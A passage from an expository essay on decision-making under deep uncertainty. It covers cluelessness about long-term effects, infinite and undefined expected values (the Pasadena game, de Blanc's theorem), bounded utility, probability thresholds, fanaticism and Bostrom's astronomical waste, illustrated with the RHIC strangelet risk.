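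Mogensen replies that on any reasonable view of the probabilities, nearly all of the difference in expected value comes from effects on the long-term future rather than from the child or the wish. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, a donation that saves one child but raises the chance of extinction by more than one in 10¹⁶ does net harm in expectation. Studies disagree about whether saving children makes the population larger or smaller. A larger population puts more strain on the natural world but may also produce more inventions, and nobody knows how either affects the risk of extinction.

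Mogensen concludes that a reasonable set of probabilities would include at least one on which giving to Make-A-Wish does more good than giving to bednets. If maximality is right, a donor who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer either.

Mogensen admits that he can't prove the set has to be so wide. A wide range of possible chances isn't enough to prove it. For example, someone might draw a coin from a bag in which each coin biased towards heads is matched by another equally biased towards tails. The coin's chance of landing heads could be almost anything, but the right credence in heads is exactly one half, because the contents of the bag are known to be symmetric. For the charities, he relies on a strong intuition that the evidence is neither symmetric nor clear enough to support a narrow range.

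Mogensen expects the same difficulty with efforts to prevent extinction. There is no good evidence that they improve the long-term future, and people can't watch what happens over thousands of years. The difficulty affects both the case for caution and the case for taking risks, since stopping a dangerous project also has remote effects. Mogensen does not recommend giving up on distributing bednets or reducing existential risk. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but he can't find a decision theory that supports them and gives due weight to both the long-term future and our ignorance of it.

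### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Using ranges of probability still requires people to list the possible outcomes. They can't, because nobody has thought of some outcomes and others are too vague to value. This problem is called unawareness. For instance, "humanity settles other planets" covers both wonderful and terrible futures, so it has no single value to multiply by its probability. Outcomes nobody has imagined are left out of the expected-value calculation.

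DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, proposes an "unawareness-inclusive expected value". We calculate each option's expected value under every plausible way of filling in the missing detail. If neither option has the higher expected value in every case, we should suspend judgment about which is better. DiGiovanni thinks we are in this position when we try to judge acts by their effects on everyone, everywhere, for all time.

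DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*, reduces the case to three premises:

1. To prefer one act to another for the sake of everyone's welfare, we need grounds for expecting that an idealised version of ourselves, able to weigh all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If our picture of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such grounds.
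3. Our picture is that coarse for any two acts.

Concern for everyone's welfare therefore never justifies choosing one act over another. This defeats the expected-value argument for caution if that argument counts all consequences, but it also defeats the claim that a speculative upside makes a risk worth taking. Other values can still justify a choice. For example, a duty not to endanger people without their consent could rule out the virus project.

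DiGiovanni argues that our ignorance of which way the unknown outcomes point doesn't make them cancel, because discovering a new consideration changes what we should expect of those still undiscovered. For example, the gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found in RHIC's safety case might suggest that physicists had missed other dangers, or that the remaining gaps were minor because the machine's critics had looked so hard. There is no evident reason for these two inferences to balance. The possibilities people think of may also be a biased sample, since people tend to notice ideas that interest them, and we can't assume there is no bias just because we don't know its direction.

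The third premise is the hardest to accept, because it covers *any* two acts. It implies that concern for everyone's welfare gives us no reason to deflect an asteroid that would otherwise wipe out humanity, since we know so little about what humanity would go on to do. Critics take implications like this as proof that the argument is wrong somewhere. DiGiovanni answers that nobody can simply see that an act has better consequences overall, because such a judgment is only as good as our knowledge of the consequences, and we know very little about them over the whole future.

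This doesn't make every decision hopeless. DiGiovanni's test is whether the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Ordinary decisions pass because people understand how their acts work, or have seen similar acts succeed before. The essay *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) objects that he moves too quickly from the claim that many questions are hard to the much stronger claim that nobody could form a reasonable judgment about them, however carefully they investigated. That objection seems fair against a claim about every pair of acts, but it is less help to someone who has only imagined a benefit and has not investigated it.

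### Must we use a best guess anyway?

The laboratory must either alter the virus or not, however uncertain everyone is. Orthodox Bayesians, who hold that a rational person has a precise credence in every possibility, conclude that we should settle on our best estimates and maximise expected value. Greaves calls this the sceptical response because it denies that complex cluelessness is a special problem. She concedes that it may be right.

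DiGiovanni replies that having to choose doesn't give us a reason to choose one option over the other. He seems right, but refusing to rank the options can leave someone worse off. Someone might be unable to rank the virus project against refraining, whether or not the project includes the certain 1,000 lives. She might then give up the project with the 1,000 lives in favour of refraining, and later give up refraining for the project without them. Neither swap looks wrong to her, but she ends up 1,000 lives worse off. DiGiovanni notes that this objection assumes a person should judge each choice without regard to earlier ones. She could avoid the loss by refusing any option that is clearly worse than one she has already turned down.

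Gregory Lewis, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, defends best-guess probabilities by pointing to how well they do in forecasting. In December 2017 he gave a 10 per cent chance that another European Union country would schedule a referendum on leaving the union or the euro before 2019. None did, so his forecast scored 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 on a rule that adds the squared errors on "yes" and "no", where lower is better. Over many questions on subjects he knew little about, he scored about 0.23 and the median forecaster about 0.32, while answering 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.5. Someone whose credence in the referendum ranged from 5 to 60 per cent couldn't have said that an even-money bet against it was better than no bet.

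Forecasting questions get answers within a year or two, and forecasters can use records of similar events. Lewis thinks questions about the distant future differ only in degree, so we should expect our guesses about them to be at least slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni finds the forecasting record weak evidence for this, because nobody has checked a guess about an act's total effect on the future. That record better supports a guess about how often viruses escape than one about whether a billion years of human history would go well.

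Lewis also complains that under maximality, a single probability assignment can block a comparison that all the others support, even if that assignment is the least plausible in the set. New evidence may not remove it. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias and the set includes every possible opinion about it. One of these is the opinion someone might hold after seeing one head and 10,000 tails. After 100 heads in a row, the chance of heads under that opinion is still only 101/10,101, or about 1 per cent. However many heads follow, some opinion in the set will still give heads a low probability.

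Lewis would average the opinions, giving less weight to the less plausible ones. This works for the coin, because after 100 heads nearly everyone would discount the stubborn opinion. It works less well if people cannot agree on the weights, as with the unknown probabilities for RHIC, where the average depended on the upper limits people chose.

Lewis's more useful proposal is to ask how easily a credence would change with further thought or evidence. A credence is resilient if it would hardly change and fragile if it would probably change a lot. Lewis uses this to explain the two kinds of cluelessness. A credence about whether helping an old lady leads to a dictator is resilient, because nobody will ever find out, so there is no point in looking into it. A credence about whether economic growth makes the long-term future better is fragile, and a researcher could improve on a first guess.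 Because so much depends on such questions, Lewis thinks people should spend more time on them and less on refining what they already know fairly well, such as how many children bednets save.

The potential value of such research is large. Suppose the best guess is that the virus project is equally likely to have an expected effect of plus or minus 10 million lives, besides the 1,000 it saves for certain. Going ahead now is worth 1,000 lives. Suppose instead that the laboratory waits for a study that gives the right answer only 51 per cent of the time, and goes ahead only if the study favours the project. The expected gain is then

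0.5 × (0.51 × 10,000,000 − 0.49 × 10,000,000 + 1,000) = 100,500 lives

The calculation assumes that the project can wait and that neither the delay nor the study does any harm. If the natural strain might appear next month, waiting could do more harm than good.

Fragile credences don't fully replace imprecise ones. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that an unstable credence is still definite while it lasts, whereas an indeterminate belief involves suspending judgment. If the laboratory had to decide today, Lewis would go by his best guess, even if he expected to change it tomorrow. Someone who thinks the evidence supports no particular guess would still have no ranking of the options. Both could agree that more research on laboratory accidents and vaccines is worthwhile.

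## What if the stakes have no upper limit?

The virus project can't kill or save many more than a billion people, so any probabilities we assign to those two outcomes give a finite expected value. The stakes claimed for the far future have no such limit. If a larger gain or loss is always possible, the expected value can be infinite or undefined.

The oldest example is the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1713. In the modern version, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and if that happens on flip *n*, the player wins 2ⁿ happy days. The chance of this is 1/2ⁿ, so every possible ending adds exactly one day to the expected value:

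(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

Every possible prize is finite, and three times out of four the player wins four days or fewer. Yet the game's expected value is infinite, so by that measure playing is worth giving up any finite number of days. The problem also spreads to other choices, as it did from Pascal's wager to going out for a hamburger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* cites Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson's point that any option with some chance of leading to this game has infinite expected value too.

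### The Pasadena game

Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, added losses. In their Pasadena game the player wins 2ⁿ/*n* if the first heads comes on an odd-numbered flip and pays 2ⁿ/*n* if it comes on an even-numbered one:

| First heads on flip | Probability | Payoff | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +8/3 | +1/3 |
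| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 |

In the order of the flips, the contributions are 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which adds up to the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. Now count two losses after each gain:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Subtracting the first loss in each group from the gain before it leaves

1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Each of these terms is half the corresponding term of the original sum, so the total is about 0.35. Both calculations include every gain and every loss exactly once.

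The order matters because the gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses, so rearranging the terms can produce any total. To get 2, we add gains until the sum passes 2, which takes eight of them and gives 2.02. We then subtract the first loss, leaving 1.52, add gains until the sum passes 2 again, subtract the next loss, and continue in the same way. The terms shrink toward zero, so the overshoots do too, and the sum settles at 2. The same method works for a million or minus a million.

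Nover and Hájek imagine writing each of a game's payoffs on a card, dropping the cards and picking them up in a different order. Nobody would say that the game has changed, but its expected value apparently has. The collider's supporter and critic face a similar problem if they can keep adding discoveries and weapons forever. They can agree on every possibility and its probability and still get different totals, depending on the order in which they add them. If the list were finite, they would only have to agree on where to stop.

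*Putting Expectations in Order* argues in reply that decision theory should be sensitive to the order in which outcomes are listed. That is easier to accept for coin flips, which have a natural sequence, than for the consequences of an experiment, which one could list by date, place or size. Even with a fixed order, the sum may not settle on a value. If the St. Petersburg prizes alternate between gains and losses, the contributions to the expected value are 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, and the running total switches between 1 and 0 for ever.

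Some games can be compared even when neither has an expected value. The Altadena game is the Pasadena game with every payoff raised by 1, so it is plainly better. Mark Colyvan subtracts one game's payoffs from the other's, outcome by outcome, before adding, which gives a difference of exactly 1. Easwaran, in *Strong and weak expectations*, instead considers repeated play. If the number of plays is fixed in advance and large enough, the average payoff is very likely to be close to 0.69 for the Pasadena game and 1.69 for the Altadena game, and he takes these as the values of a single play.

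Alexander (2011) uses a modified Pasadena game in *Expectations and choiceworthiness* to argue that such averages may be a very poor guide to a single play. This is a serious problem for arguments about existential risk, because humanity can go extinct only once and there are no repeated outcomes to average.

### De Blanc's theorem

The Pasadena game may seem too contrived to matter. However, de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that the same trouble arises for a very general kind of reasoner. "Utility" here is a number for how good an outcome is. The reasoner chooses an input to an environment it doesn't fully understand, and gets an output it values. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

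- The reasoner gives a probability above zero to every environment that a computer program could simulate and that fits what it has observed.
- A computable rule sets a minimum for each of these probabilities. For example, the minimum might halve with each step down a list of all programs.
- Utilities have no limit in size, and a program can find outputs whose utility is larger in size than any number one names.

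It follows that the expected utility of any input the reasoner hasn't already tried does not exist.

The proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast probabilities shrink. Let *B*(*n*) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs produces. No program can compute *B*, and de Blanc shows that *B* exceeds every computable function infinitely often. He turns the programs that produce these numbers into environments that match all the observations so far and then deliver an outcome whose utility is at least *B*(*n*) in size. The minimum probabilities shrink at a computable rate, so the size of the utility exceeds one divided by the probability infinitely often. Infinitely many terms of the expected-utility sum are therefore at least 1 in size, so the sum can't converge.

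Yudkowsky's mugger exploits the same mismatch, needing only a few more carets to threaten vastly more people. De Blanc's result is more general. It doesn't require a mugger to make an offer, because the reasoner's own list of possibilities already contains all the threats and promises.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the theorem from single inputs to policies, which are complete plans for responding to whatever happens. If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy, cautious or risky, is either infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. An undefined total is not zero, so it does not support the claim that the gains and losses cancel.

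One can avoid the theorem's conclusion by dropping an assumption. The 2009 version assumes that utility depends only on what the reasoner perceives, which de Blanc compares to caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family itself. He thinks this may be his most questionable assumption, but dropping it does not guarantee a finite answer. Considering fewer environments could also work, but the reasoner would have to be certain that the excluded ones are false. De Blanc suggests that the simplest approach may be to put a limit on utility.

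### Infinite washout

De Blanc's reasoner has to consider strange environments, but Schwitzgebel argues that ordinary physics may be enough to cause the problem. Raising your hand changes the paths of particles, which change the paths of others, and so on. He thinks the most straightforward reading of current physics is that the universe will last for ever, long after the stars have burnt out, and that chance fluctuations will occasionally produce whole new galaxies. The effects of raising your hand would eventually help an astronomer there win a prize, and would also give a diplomat cancer, leading to a war. Almost everything we do would have infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones.

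Suppose you can give a million dollars to an effective charity, with a near-term value of *m*, or spend it on burning down the house of a neighbour with an annoying dog, with a value of *n*. The totals are

*m* + ∞ − ∞ and *n* + ∞ − ∞

Neither the value of charity nor the value of arson is defined, so the near-term difference between them can't settle which is better. Doubting the physics doesn't help, because even at 0.1 per cent credence in this picture, the value of the donation is 0.999*m* + 0.001(∞ − ∞), which is still undefined. If one assumes that good effects outweigh bad ones in the long run, both options are worth infinity. Nor can one assume that the effects balance, because if they occur at random, there is no limit to how far the running total can stray from zero.

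Philosophers have tried to compare such prospects without totalling them. Easwaran based a method on dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good in every respect and better in some. Schwitzgebel objects that the method covers only a limited range of cases. The donation and the arson fall outside that range, because each turns out better in some distant places and worse in others. Hayden Wilkinson found that in cases like this the outcome is equally likely to go to plus or minus infinity, which gives no reason to choose either option.

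Christian Tarsney and Wilkinson suggest a more promising approach, comparing the options at each location before adding anything up. If a galaxy in the remote future is just as likely to have a war whether you donate or burn the house, the difference there is zero. Adding the differences would then leave *m* − *n*, the commonsense answer. Schwitzgebel doubts that this always works. Some locations might have infinite or undefined value, so that subtracting one option's value from the other's doesn't give zero. Some choices might also make a difference that never dies away, such as sending light signals towards galactic north instead of south.

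These doubts are reasonable, but a method that can't rank charity above arson needs replacing regardless of one's view on existential risk. Tarsney and Wilkinson's approach extends Greaves's argument about the old lady, in which remote effects can be ignored because they are equally likely either way. If it works, extinction still counts as a loss, and any real difference the collider makes to the chance of a life-saving discovery counts too. The approach therefore restores both the case for caution and the objection to it, but the probabilities behind them remain as uncertain as before.

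One could also stop counting when the last stars burn out, on the grounds that nobody knows what happens afterwards. Schwitzgebel replies that we are just as ignorant about a billion years from now, so the same reasoning would support an earlier cutoff. Even if we counted only the next few generations, Kent's 120 expected deaths would still be included.

### Putting a limit on value

Bounded utility limits how good or bad any outcome can be. More happy lives can always be better, but each adds less than the one before, and the total never passes the limit. Every expected value is then finite. The most widely used axioms of expected utility theory also imply such a limit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Under one of them, continuity, if you prefer *C* to *B* and *B* to *A*, some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*. If *C* were infinitely good, any chance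 of it, however small, would be better than *B*. Someone who believes in unlimited value can reject the axiom, and Nover and Hájek reject bounded utility as a solution to their game.

A limit also restricts what a speculative upside can do. Suppose the value of a future with *N* lives is

*N*/(*N* + *K*)

where *K* is the number of lives at which value reaches half its maximum of 1. If humanity can expect 10¹⁷ more lives without a disaster, extinction loses the value of those lives, and the most that any discovery could add is the distance from there to 1. With ordinary benefits left out, the smallest break-even probability is the loss divided by the largest gain, times *p*:

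| *K* | Value lost in extinction | Largest possible gain | Smallest break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ lives | 0.909 | 0.091 | 10 times *p* |
| 10¹⁷ lives | 0.5 | 0.5 | *p* |
| 10²⁰ lives | 0.001 | 0.999 | One-thousandth of *p* |

In the top row, humanity's prospects are already close to the best possible, so an upside must be at least ten times as likely as extinction to offset it. This is a strong case for caution, and assuming a larger galaxy does not weaken it. In the bottom row, prospects could improve so much that an upside a thousand times less likely than extinction can offset it. A bound therefore keeps the break-even probability from falling to zero, but the level of the bound determines how low the probability can go. Observation cannot determine *K*, which expresses a view about how much very large numbers of lives matter.

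Limiting utility may not prevent Pascal's mugging if the limit is very high. Kosonen (2022) notes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that the mugging still works when the limit is high enough, because the mugger can offer an amount of utility just below it.

The limit can also make our decisions depend on people we will never meet. Suppose, in the middle row, that 10²⁰ happy lives exist in distant galaxies whatever we do. The universe's value is then already close to the limit, so the value lost if humanity dies out falls from 0.5 to about one-millionth, and the smallest break-even probability drops to a thousandth of *p*. It is hard to believe that whether RHIC is worth the risk depends on how many aliens there are. Kosonen raises the related objection that if we value a population by adding up everyone's welfare and then limit utility, we will sometimes have to choose a prospect that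 is better for nobody and worse for some people.

Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, defend bounded utility and prove a result that makes it look less arbitrary. The average payoff from a series of Pasadena games approaches 0.69 as the series gets longer, and people with different bounded utility scales will nearly agree on the value of that average if the series is long enough. They may disagree about shorter series, and the value of a single game depends on each person's scale. So two people with different bounds can both reason correctly about the same experiment and reach opposite conclusions.

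### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The naturalist Buffon proposed a simpler remedy in 1777. He observed that a healthy man of fifty-six doesn't worry about dying in the next twenty-four hours, though the odds against it, according to mortality tables, are only 10,189 to 1. He concluded that people may disregard any probability of one in 10,000 or less. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a modern version of the idea, and Kosonen examines several others. An obvious objection to Buffon is that people might be wrong to ignore such risks.

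Buffon's threshold, like an even-handed standard of evidence, removes both the strangelet risk and the life-saving discovery from the decision about RHIC. A lower threshold of, say, one in a trillion would keep a strangelet risk at the supernova bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ but exclude a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of saving 10¹⁷ lives. It wouldn't limit the size of the benefit, however, so a supporter could claim that a discovery has a chance just above one in a trillion and would save about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ lives, enough to offset the 120 expected deaths. Since nobody has measured the chance, the threshold alone can't refute the claim.

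Another difficulty, often called the partition problem, is deciding what counts as one possibility. It arose with the mugger's blow, which Hiller and Hasan divided into moments that were each too unlikely to matter. Similarly, each of the roughly 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders of a pack of 52 cards has a probability far below any sensible threshold, yet every shuffle produces one of them.

The same thing can happen with a collider. If the risk is as high as the supernova bound allows, each of RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years has a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of making a dangerous strangelet. With a threshold of one in a trillion, we could ignore each collision on its own, even though the total risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is well above the threshold. A critic can make a benefit disappear in the same way, by splitting the chance of a discovery into separate chances for each day it could happen and each disaster it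 could prevent.

One version that Kosonen considers, tail discounting, avoids some of this by ranking all the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends. This lets us group together all the ways humanity might die out. Suppose the chance of extinction this century from all causes is 20 per cent, and RHIC would raise it by 2 × 10⁻⁸. Extinction as a whole is far above the threshold, so the increase counts even though it is tiny. A discovery that prevents extinction counts for the same reason. But a benefit that would give humanity a thousand times as many descendants is ignored if a future that good is very unlikely from any cause. Tail discounting can therefore stop an extravagant benefit from cancelling the case for caution, but not a modest one.

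A gamble's expected value can depend on which tiny probabilities people choose to ignore. Sprenger and Heesen point out that ignoring a sufficiently improbable set of bad outcomes makes the Pasadena game infinitely good, and ignoring a similar set of good outcomes makes it infinitely bad. They object to the seemingly fair option of cutting off the best and worst outcomes equally, because it assumes there is a privileged way of choosing what to ignore.

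Thresholds also lead to different advice for individuals and groups. Wiblin, in *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either*, estimates that a volunteer on an American presidential campaign has between a one-in-100,000 and a one-in-10-million chance of changing the result. Nobody calls that a Pascal's mugging. He guesses that a talented person who devotes their life to preventing a global catastrophe has a chance of success only ten or a hundred times smaller. If the threshold is one in a billion and each person's chance of making a project succeed is one in 10 billion, each should refuse to join. But a hundred people considering it together have a chance of about one in 100 million, so they should go ahead.

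Wiblin used this to defend work on existential risk, but it also applies to causing catastrophes. If a hundred laboratories each run an experiment with a one-in-10-billion chance of killing everyone, each director can ignore the danger, although a government that licenses all of them can't. The same is true if each experiment has a tiny chance of a life-saving discovery. Applying the threshold to the whole group means counting both the danger and the benefit, but it doesn't show which is larger.

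### Doubting large claims

Another approach is to become more sceptical as the claimed stakes rise. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason for this in reply to Yudkowsky. If the fate of 3^^^^3 people depends on one person, hardly any of them can be that person. Your probability of being that person, before you look at the evidence, should therefore be extremely low and fall roughly in proportion to the number of people affected. This argument supports the low prior independently of any wish to avoid paying Pascal's mugger.

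A penalty of this kind makes exaggeration useless. Suppose a discovery that saves 6 billion people has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸, and a supporter keeps enlarging the imagined benefit. Its expected value in lives depends on how quickly its probability shrinks:

| Imagined gain | Probability stays the same | Probability falls in proportion | Probability falls with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion lives | 120 | 120 | 120 |
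| 6 trillion lives | 120,000 | 120 | 0.12 |
| 6 quadrillion lives | 120 million | 120 | 0.00012 |

Under Hanson's penalty, shown in the third column, a larger claim is worth no more than a smaller one, and under the steeper penalty it is worth less. A prior that shrinks fast enough to give finite totals also violates de Blanc's second assumption, because no computable rule gives a lower bound on its probabilities.

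The penalty applies to harms and benefits alike, so it treats them unequally only when their claimed sizes or the evidence for them differ. If the estimate of 120 expected deaths is accepted and the supporter needs a benefit a thousand times larger to offset them, a steep penalty favours caution. But the same penalty also weakens arguments for caution that count 10¹⁷ future lives, because that claim is enormous too. The chance of making a strangelet depends on physics, not on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted, so the 6 billion people alive still count. The penalty applies to the further claim that a few physicists in 1999 had power over the fate of a million times as many people as had ever lived. Evidence can outweigh the penalty, and a tested physical mechanism for either the danger or the discovery would strengthen that side's case more than any increase in the number of lives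 it claims are at stake.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, proposed a different adjustment. Experience gives us a rough idea of how much good actions usually do, and we should combine this with any new estimate according to how reliable the estimate is. Let *m* be the average value of ordinary actions, *s* their spread (the standard deviation), *x* the new estimate and *e* its likely error. If both follow a bell curve, the adjusted value is

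(*me*² + *xs*²)/(*e*² + *s*²)

If *m* is 0 and *s* is 1, an estimate of 2 with an error of 1 becomes 1, but an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 becomes only 0.001. A vast benefit that is only a guess is therefore worth less than a small one with decent evidence. The same applies to a guessed disaster, as long as the average is zero.

If ordinary actions do some good on average, the adjustment can favour taking risks. Let *m* be 0.5, as a supporter of scientific research might suggest. An estimated loss of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 then becomes a gain of about 0.5, so a poorly supported warning of disaster becomes a slight recommendation to proceed. If the error is only 10, the result is a loss of about 9.4. The adjustment is a fair way to treat a vague fear about an ordinary experiment, but it is less convincing for extinction, because we can learn little from a past without extinctions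 about how an act that could cause one differs from other acts.

Correcting for mistakes can sometimes raise an estimate. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue by having a friend, Arnauld, help Pascal plan for future muggers. In the example, half of them have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other half 10⁻²⁰, but Pascal can't tell them apart, so the average chance is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ whichever he guesses. Each mugger promises a reward large enough that Pascal will estimate the offer's expected value at 1.5 times the value of his wallet. If he guesses the higher probability, the offer is really worth only about 0.75 wallets. If he guesses the lower one, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, and the offer is really worth more than 7,500 wallets. Pascal concludes that he should turn down the muggers who seem especially honest and pay the ones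 who seem especially dishonest.

Russell's more realistic model, in which Pascal has some ability to judge people, gives a similar result. An estimate of 10⁻¹² should fall by a factor of 225, but an estimate of 10⁻²⁰ should rise. In both cases, a large enough offer is still worth accepting. For RHIC, a very low guess for *q* might be too low, just as a low guess for *p* might be, so knowing that people misjudge tiny probabilities doesn't by itself favour caution.

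### Accepting fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that for any chance, however tiny, some good is so great that this chance of getting it is better than a modest good for certain. Bounding utility avoids fanaticism, as does ignoring probabilities below some threshold. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every way of avoiding it has serious drawbacks.

We can put their argument as a series of swaps. You have one happy year of life for certain, and someone offers you a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years instead. That seems a good deal. So does the next swap, which again cuts the probability by a thousandth and multiplies the reward by ten, to 100 years. After 20,000 such swaps, you have about a two-in-a-billion chance of 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and will almost certainly die at once.

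Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it endorses the whole series. A theory that rejects one of the swaps is timid, because it passes up a gain, however large, to avoid a slight increase in risk. The remaining option is to accept every swap but deny that the last gamble is better than the certain year, which means giving up transitivity. Stefánsson's results on precaution also challenge transitivity.

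Timidity can be a form of caution when utility is bounded. Someone who thinks humanity's prospects are already close to the best possible will refuse to gamble them on an even larger future. A probability threshold, however, also lets people ignore small chances of disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Yoaav Isaacs's proof that one such threshold rule, combined with another principle its defender accepts, will sometimes lead people to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

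Wilkinson thinks we should accept fanaticism. Besides the trouble with swaps, he argues that people who reject it must let remote events affect their choices. For example, how much good there was in ancient Egypt can change which of two gambles they prefer today, even though neither gamble affects the Egyptians. The aliens who made extinction matter less under bounded utility are a similar case. He adds that people who reject fanaticism sometimes won't rank two gambles the way they already know they would if they learned more.

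These are strong objections, but fanaticism has implications that are at least as hard to accept. In a dialogue by Kosonen, Satan offers Pascal a coin flip. On heads, he will create a thousand googolplex happy planets like Earth, and on tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years. He will repeat the offer every fifty years, about 20 million times before life on Earth becomes impossible. The coin is so biased that the chance of even one head in all those flips is one in a googolplex. The expected gain is a thousand happy planets, so Pascal accepts, and humanity suffers for fifty years with almost no prospect of anything better.

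In this case, a speculative upside reverses the case for caution even though the catastrophe is practically certain. Kosonen points out that refusing is overwhelmingly likely to work out better even over 20 million offers, although people often defend maximising expected value by saying that it pays off in the long run. She reviews the arguments and finds that some plausible principles imply fanaticism while others rule it out, so any position means giving up something that seems obviously true.

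A fanatic can't dismiss either the strangelet or the life-saving discovery for being improbable, and so has to compare the expected harm, *pD*, with the expected benefit, *qU*. With no limit on *U*, *qU* could be larger however small *q* is. The fanatic can then defend caution only with a reason to think that the chance of a gain shrinks at least as fast as the gain grows, or that closing the collider offers chances just as good.

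## Does a permanent loss weigh more than a missed or delayed gain?

The lack of an upper limit on gains matters less when the gain is the same future that extinction would destroy. Suppose a supporter of a new technology says it could secure a billion good years for humanity, and a critic says it could kill everyone and so prevent those same billion years. Doubling the value of that future doubles both the gain and the loss, so the supporter and critic can ignore its value and ask only whether the technology makes that future more or less likely.

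Let *V* be the value of that future and *s* humanity's chance of reaching it without the technology. The technology has a probability *p* of causing extinction, and if it doesn't, the chance of reaching the future becomes *t*. Ignoring everything else, the expected value is *sV* without the technology and (1 − *p*)*tV* with it, so using it is better when

*t* > *s*/(1 − *p*)

The condition doesn't depend on *V*. If humanity's chance of a great future is 50 per cent and the technology carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, it has to raise the survivors' chance above 55.6 per cent to justify that risk. Because *t*, the survivors' chance, can't be higher than 1, some risks are too large to justify in this way. If humanity already has a 95 per cent chance of a great future, a technology with more than a 5 per cent risk of extinction can only lower that chance.

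The life-saving discovery at RHIC is an upside of this kind. If *s* is 50 per cent and the strangelet risk is at the supernova bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸, the discovery would have to raise humanity's chance of reaching a great future by more than one in 100 million to outweigh the risk. That is half the strangelet risk, because humanity had only a 50 per cent chance of reaching that future anyway. A supporter can still claim that the discovery would also make the future better, but without that claim, a given fall in the chance of reaching it counts exactly as much as an equal rise.

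### Delay and failure

Humanity would still get most of a great future if it got there late. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated how much this matters, starting with the case for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. If computers could run simulated minds, it would mean about 10²⁹ fewer.

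These numbers seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. But galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the date of settlement by years or decades at most. Bostrom concluded that for a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The reasoning is easy to reconstruct. If the future would last a billion years, with its value spread evenly over them, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 per cent of it. (People now often use "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction, as an online reference entry also called *Astronomical waste* notes, but Bostrom meant the cost of delay.)

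At this exchange rate, a risk at the supernova bound is as bad as a 20-year delay. Postponing RHIC for a year of further safety work would be worthwhile if the work removed more than a twentieth of that risk, even if the postponement somehow delayed all human progress by a year.

Bostrom thought utilitarians could therefore simplify their goal to "Minimize existential risk!" In *Existential Risks* he had already proposed maximising the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Following this rule doesn't always mean doing nothing. Existential disasters include permanent losses of potential as well as extinction, so a society that gave up advanced technology for ever out of caution might cause one.

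The figure of 10 million years depends on a long and safe future, so Thorstad's objection to ignoring other risks applies here too. If existential risk stays at 20 per cent per century, humanity has about a 1 per cent chance of dying out in any four and a half years, so a delay of that length is about as bad as an extra percentage point of risk. At a constant 1 per cent per century, the equivalent delay is about 100 years.

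The figure also depends on counting people who would never exist if humanity died out. Bostrom considered a view that leaves them out. On that view, extinction would take an average of about 40 years from each of some 6 billion people, which he compared in scale to poverty, hunger and disease. But he also thought there was at least a 1 per cent chance that technology would let some people now alive live long enough to enjoy the settled galaxy. Anyone who died during a delay would lose that chance permanently, even if the delay hardly mattered to humanity as a whole. If 1 per cent of the present population dies each year, a one-year delay would take as much of this reward from present people as a 1 per cent risk of extinction would. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of only one year, instead of 10 million. Models of when to build superintelligence are attempts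 to measure this trade-off.

### The value of waiting

People who wait may also learn something before it is too late to change their minds. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) showed that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for putting off an irreversible step, such as developing a natural area. A developer can build on a wilderness next year if it is still there, but nobody can turn a built-up area back into wilderness. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, and economists usually call Arrow and Fisher's version quasi-option value. According to the OECD, quasi-option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn.

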